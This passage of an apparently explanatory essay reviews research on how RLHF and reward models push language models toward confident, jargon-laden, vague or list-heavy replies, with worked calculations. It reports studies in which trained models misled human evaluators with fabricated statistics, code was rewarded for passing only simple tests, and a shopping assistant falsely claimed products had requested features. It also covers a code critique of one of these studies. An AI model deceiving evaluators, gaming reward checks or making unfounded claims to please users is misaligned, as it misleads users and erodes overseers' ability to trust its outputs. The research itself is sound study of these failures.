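If only the score mattered, training would push the model to write the confident reply every time, however small its lead. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the original odds of the confident reply by e^(0.20/β). For a model that originally wrote both kinds equally often, a β of 0.1 gives

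e^(0.20 / 0.1) = 7.4 to 1

The model now writes the confident reply 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 55% of the time. Halving the penalty raises the share to 98%.

Confident wording can also outweigh accuracy. Suppose errors are so hard to spot that raters choose a right reply over an equally confident wrong one only 52% of the time. Being right then adds ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08 to the score. If the effects of confidence and accuracy add up, a confident wrong reply scores 0.12 higher than a hesitant right one. A confident right reply still scores highest, so this is mainly a problem when the model does not have the right answer.

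### What raters overlook

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether assertive wording hides errors. The researchers told several models, all now long outdated, to answer in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the replies, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive replies than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

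Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the replies, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the replies seemed. This does not show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. In a separate analysis, refusing to answer lowered the overall rating far more than a factual error did. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage refusals more than factual errors.

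*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF teaches models to produce text that looks like knowledge, because raters penalise admissions of uncertainty. This is plausible, but in 2023 there was little evidence that RLHF itself made models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this result preliminary.

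### What reward models add

A reward model can exaggerate what raters like, or learn a preference that they do not have. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by rewriting replies to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For example, a technical rewrite turns the statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models and three chatbots chose between the plain and altered versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

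For jargon and vagueness, the reward models favored a different reply from most people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. In a sample of the human ratings used to train them, raters had chosen the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one reply contained it. This is close to the 55% in the example above, and the reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference from it. The people in the new test did not share that preference, perhaps because the jargon was more obvious when the replies differed in little else.

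Lists differ in that reward models and people mostly agree about them. In the training sample, raters chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The reward models strongly favoured lists, as did people in the new test, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. Models may therefore write so many lists because people like them.

Across all five features, the correlation with preference averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The opposite signs matter more, because they mean that people, on average, slightly disliked the features the reward model liked.

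The preference for longer replies is older. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the ratings.

Newer reward models do not always favour longer replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and long versions of correct answers to maths questions. An older type of reward model favoured the long versions, while some of the best recent ones penalised them. Developers can evidently reverse this bias, though they may overcorrect.

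Bharadwaj and colleagues also reduced the biases they found by adding training examples in which the altered reply was the worse one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. Scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed.

These studies did not test whether raters or reward models favour citations. The closest evidence comes from a study, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that found reward models favour invented supporting details. If that preference is widespread, training could encourage models to add details that look like evidence.

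### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One method asks for a probability, c, with each answer, and gives a score of −(c − Z)², where Z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question. If it always states 95%, its average score is

−(0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95²) = −0.36

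If it states 60%, the average improves to −0.24, the best possible for that accuracy. Under this scheme, overconfidence costs the model points.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found in experiments that reward schemes that favoured overconfidence or underconfidence tended to produce it. Developers therefore partly determine how sure a model sounds, even if they do not do so deliberately.

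A good reward scheme may still fail if the model rarely expresses doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, three small open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Their confidence clustered at a few high values whether they were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so it could rarely reward low confidence. Training brought average confidence closer to average accuracy, but the models did not learn to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

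### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

If raters miss errors, RLHF could teach a model to win their approval without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model with two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the second model for code that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

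Evaluators then judged whether answers were correct, without knowing which version of the model had written them. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
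| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. After training, the passage model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. For example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

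Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

The evidence from this experiment is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

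The programming result has another weakness. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, not for handling difficult cases, so it is not surprising that its code looked better than it was. These problems make the figures in the table unreliable as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

### Does it make models indifferent to truth?

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. They studied shopping assistants based on two small Llama models, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The customer asked for a particular feature but could see only the prices, while the assistant had a list of product details. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

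| What the list said | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the assistant pointed out that the list did not give the screen type for two of the televisions. After training, it suggested that those two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

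To find out whether training had only confused the models, Liang and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions about the products. They treated the probability a model gave to "true" as its internal belief, p, and compared it with what the model claimed. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that systematically asserts what it rates as false also gets a low index, so a low value does not by itself indicate honesty.

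The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models could still largely identify the truth but no longer reported it reliably. Their conclusion depends on whether a multiple-choice answer is a good measure of what a model knows.

These results show what can happen when training rewards a customer's satisfaction before the customer has tried the product. They are weaker evidence about chatbots in general, because the shopping scenarios and the trained models came from the same earlier project and the effects were much smaller elsewhere. For example, unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping test, but by 9.4% in a test with 100 other assistant roles and 4.2% on political questions. The labels for such claims are also uncertain, because people agreed on them only slightly better than chance.

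Training also increased vague wording, such as "many experts say", in all three tests. This increase and the reward models' preference for vagueness suggest that ratings do more than make models more confident. A vague statement is hard to fault, so it can avoid the penalty for an error without expressing doubt.

### Other explanations for how models argue

Ratings may not be the main reason that models rely so much on logic and evidence. Models learn from much expository text, such as reference works, textbooks and news, and may already write this way before anyone rates their replies. Poungpeth and colleagues compared models only with people on Reddit, and the models' heavy use of reasoning might look ordinary compared with an encyclopedia's.

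Instructions are another possible cause. A model told to be helpful will tend to explain why something happens when a user asks, and a model told to be balanced may be less likely to stir up anger. Liang and colleagues showed that instructions can change a model's style without further training. When they told GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by about 26% for both models.

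Rules against manipulation could explain why some appeals are missing. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models either cannot use threats and time pressure effectively or have learned to avoid them. If developers train models not to pressure users emotionally, reasoning and evidence will make up a larger share of the models' appeals. Such training would fit the models' frequent encouragement and rare use of negative emotion. But the same pattern would appear if raters preferred encouragement to threats, so it does not show that rules are responsible.

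Differences between models in the audit, such as Qwen3's greater use of affirmation, suggest that developers' choices matter. However, developers may use different text, raters and rules, and a comparison between companies cannot separate the effects of these. Comparisons within one company are somewhat more informative. GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive and less accurate than the August 2024 version. Both versions of GPT-4o presumably learned from much the same text, so the training that followed is the more likely cause of that difference.

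A better test would follow one model through its training and count the kinds of argument it uses at each stage. If it already relies on logic and evidence before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the text it first learned from is probably responsible. If that reliance appears only after RLHF, the raters or the reward model are more likely causes. To test the effect of rules against manipulation, researchers could train two copies of the model that differ only in those rules and compare how often each uses emotional pressure.
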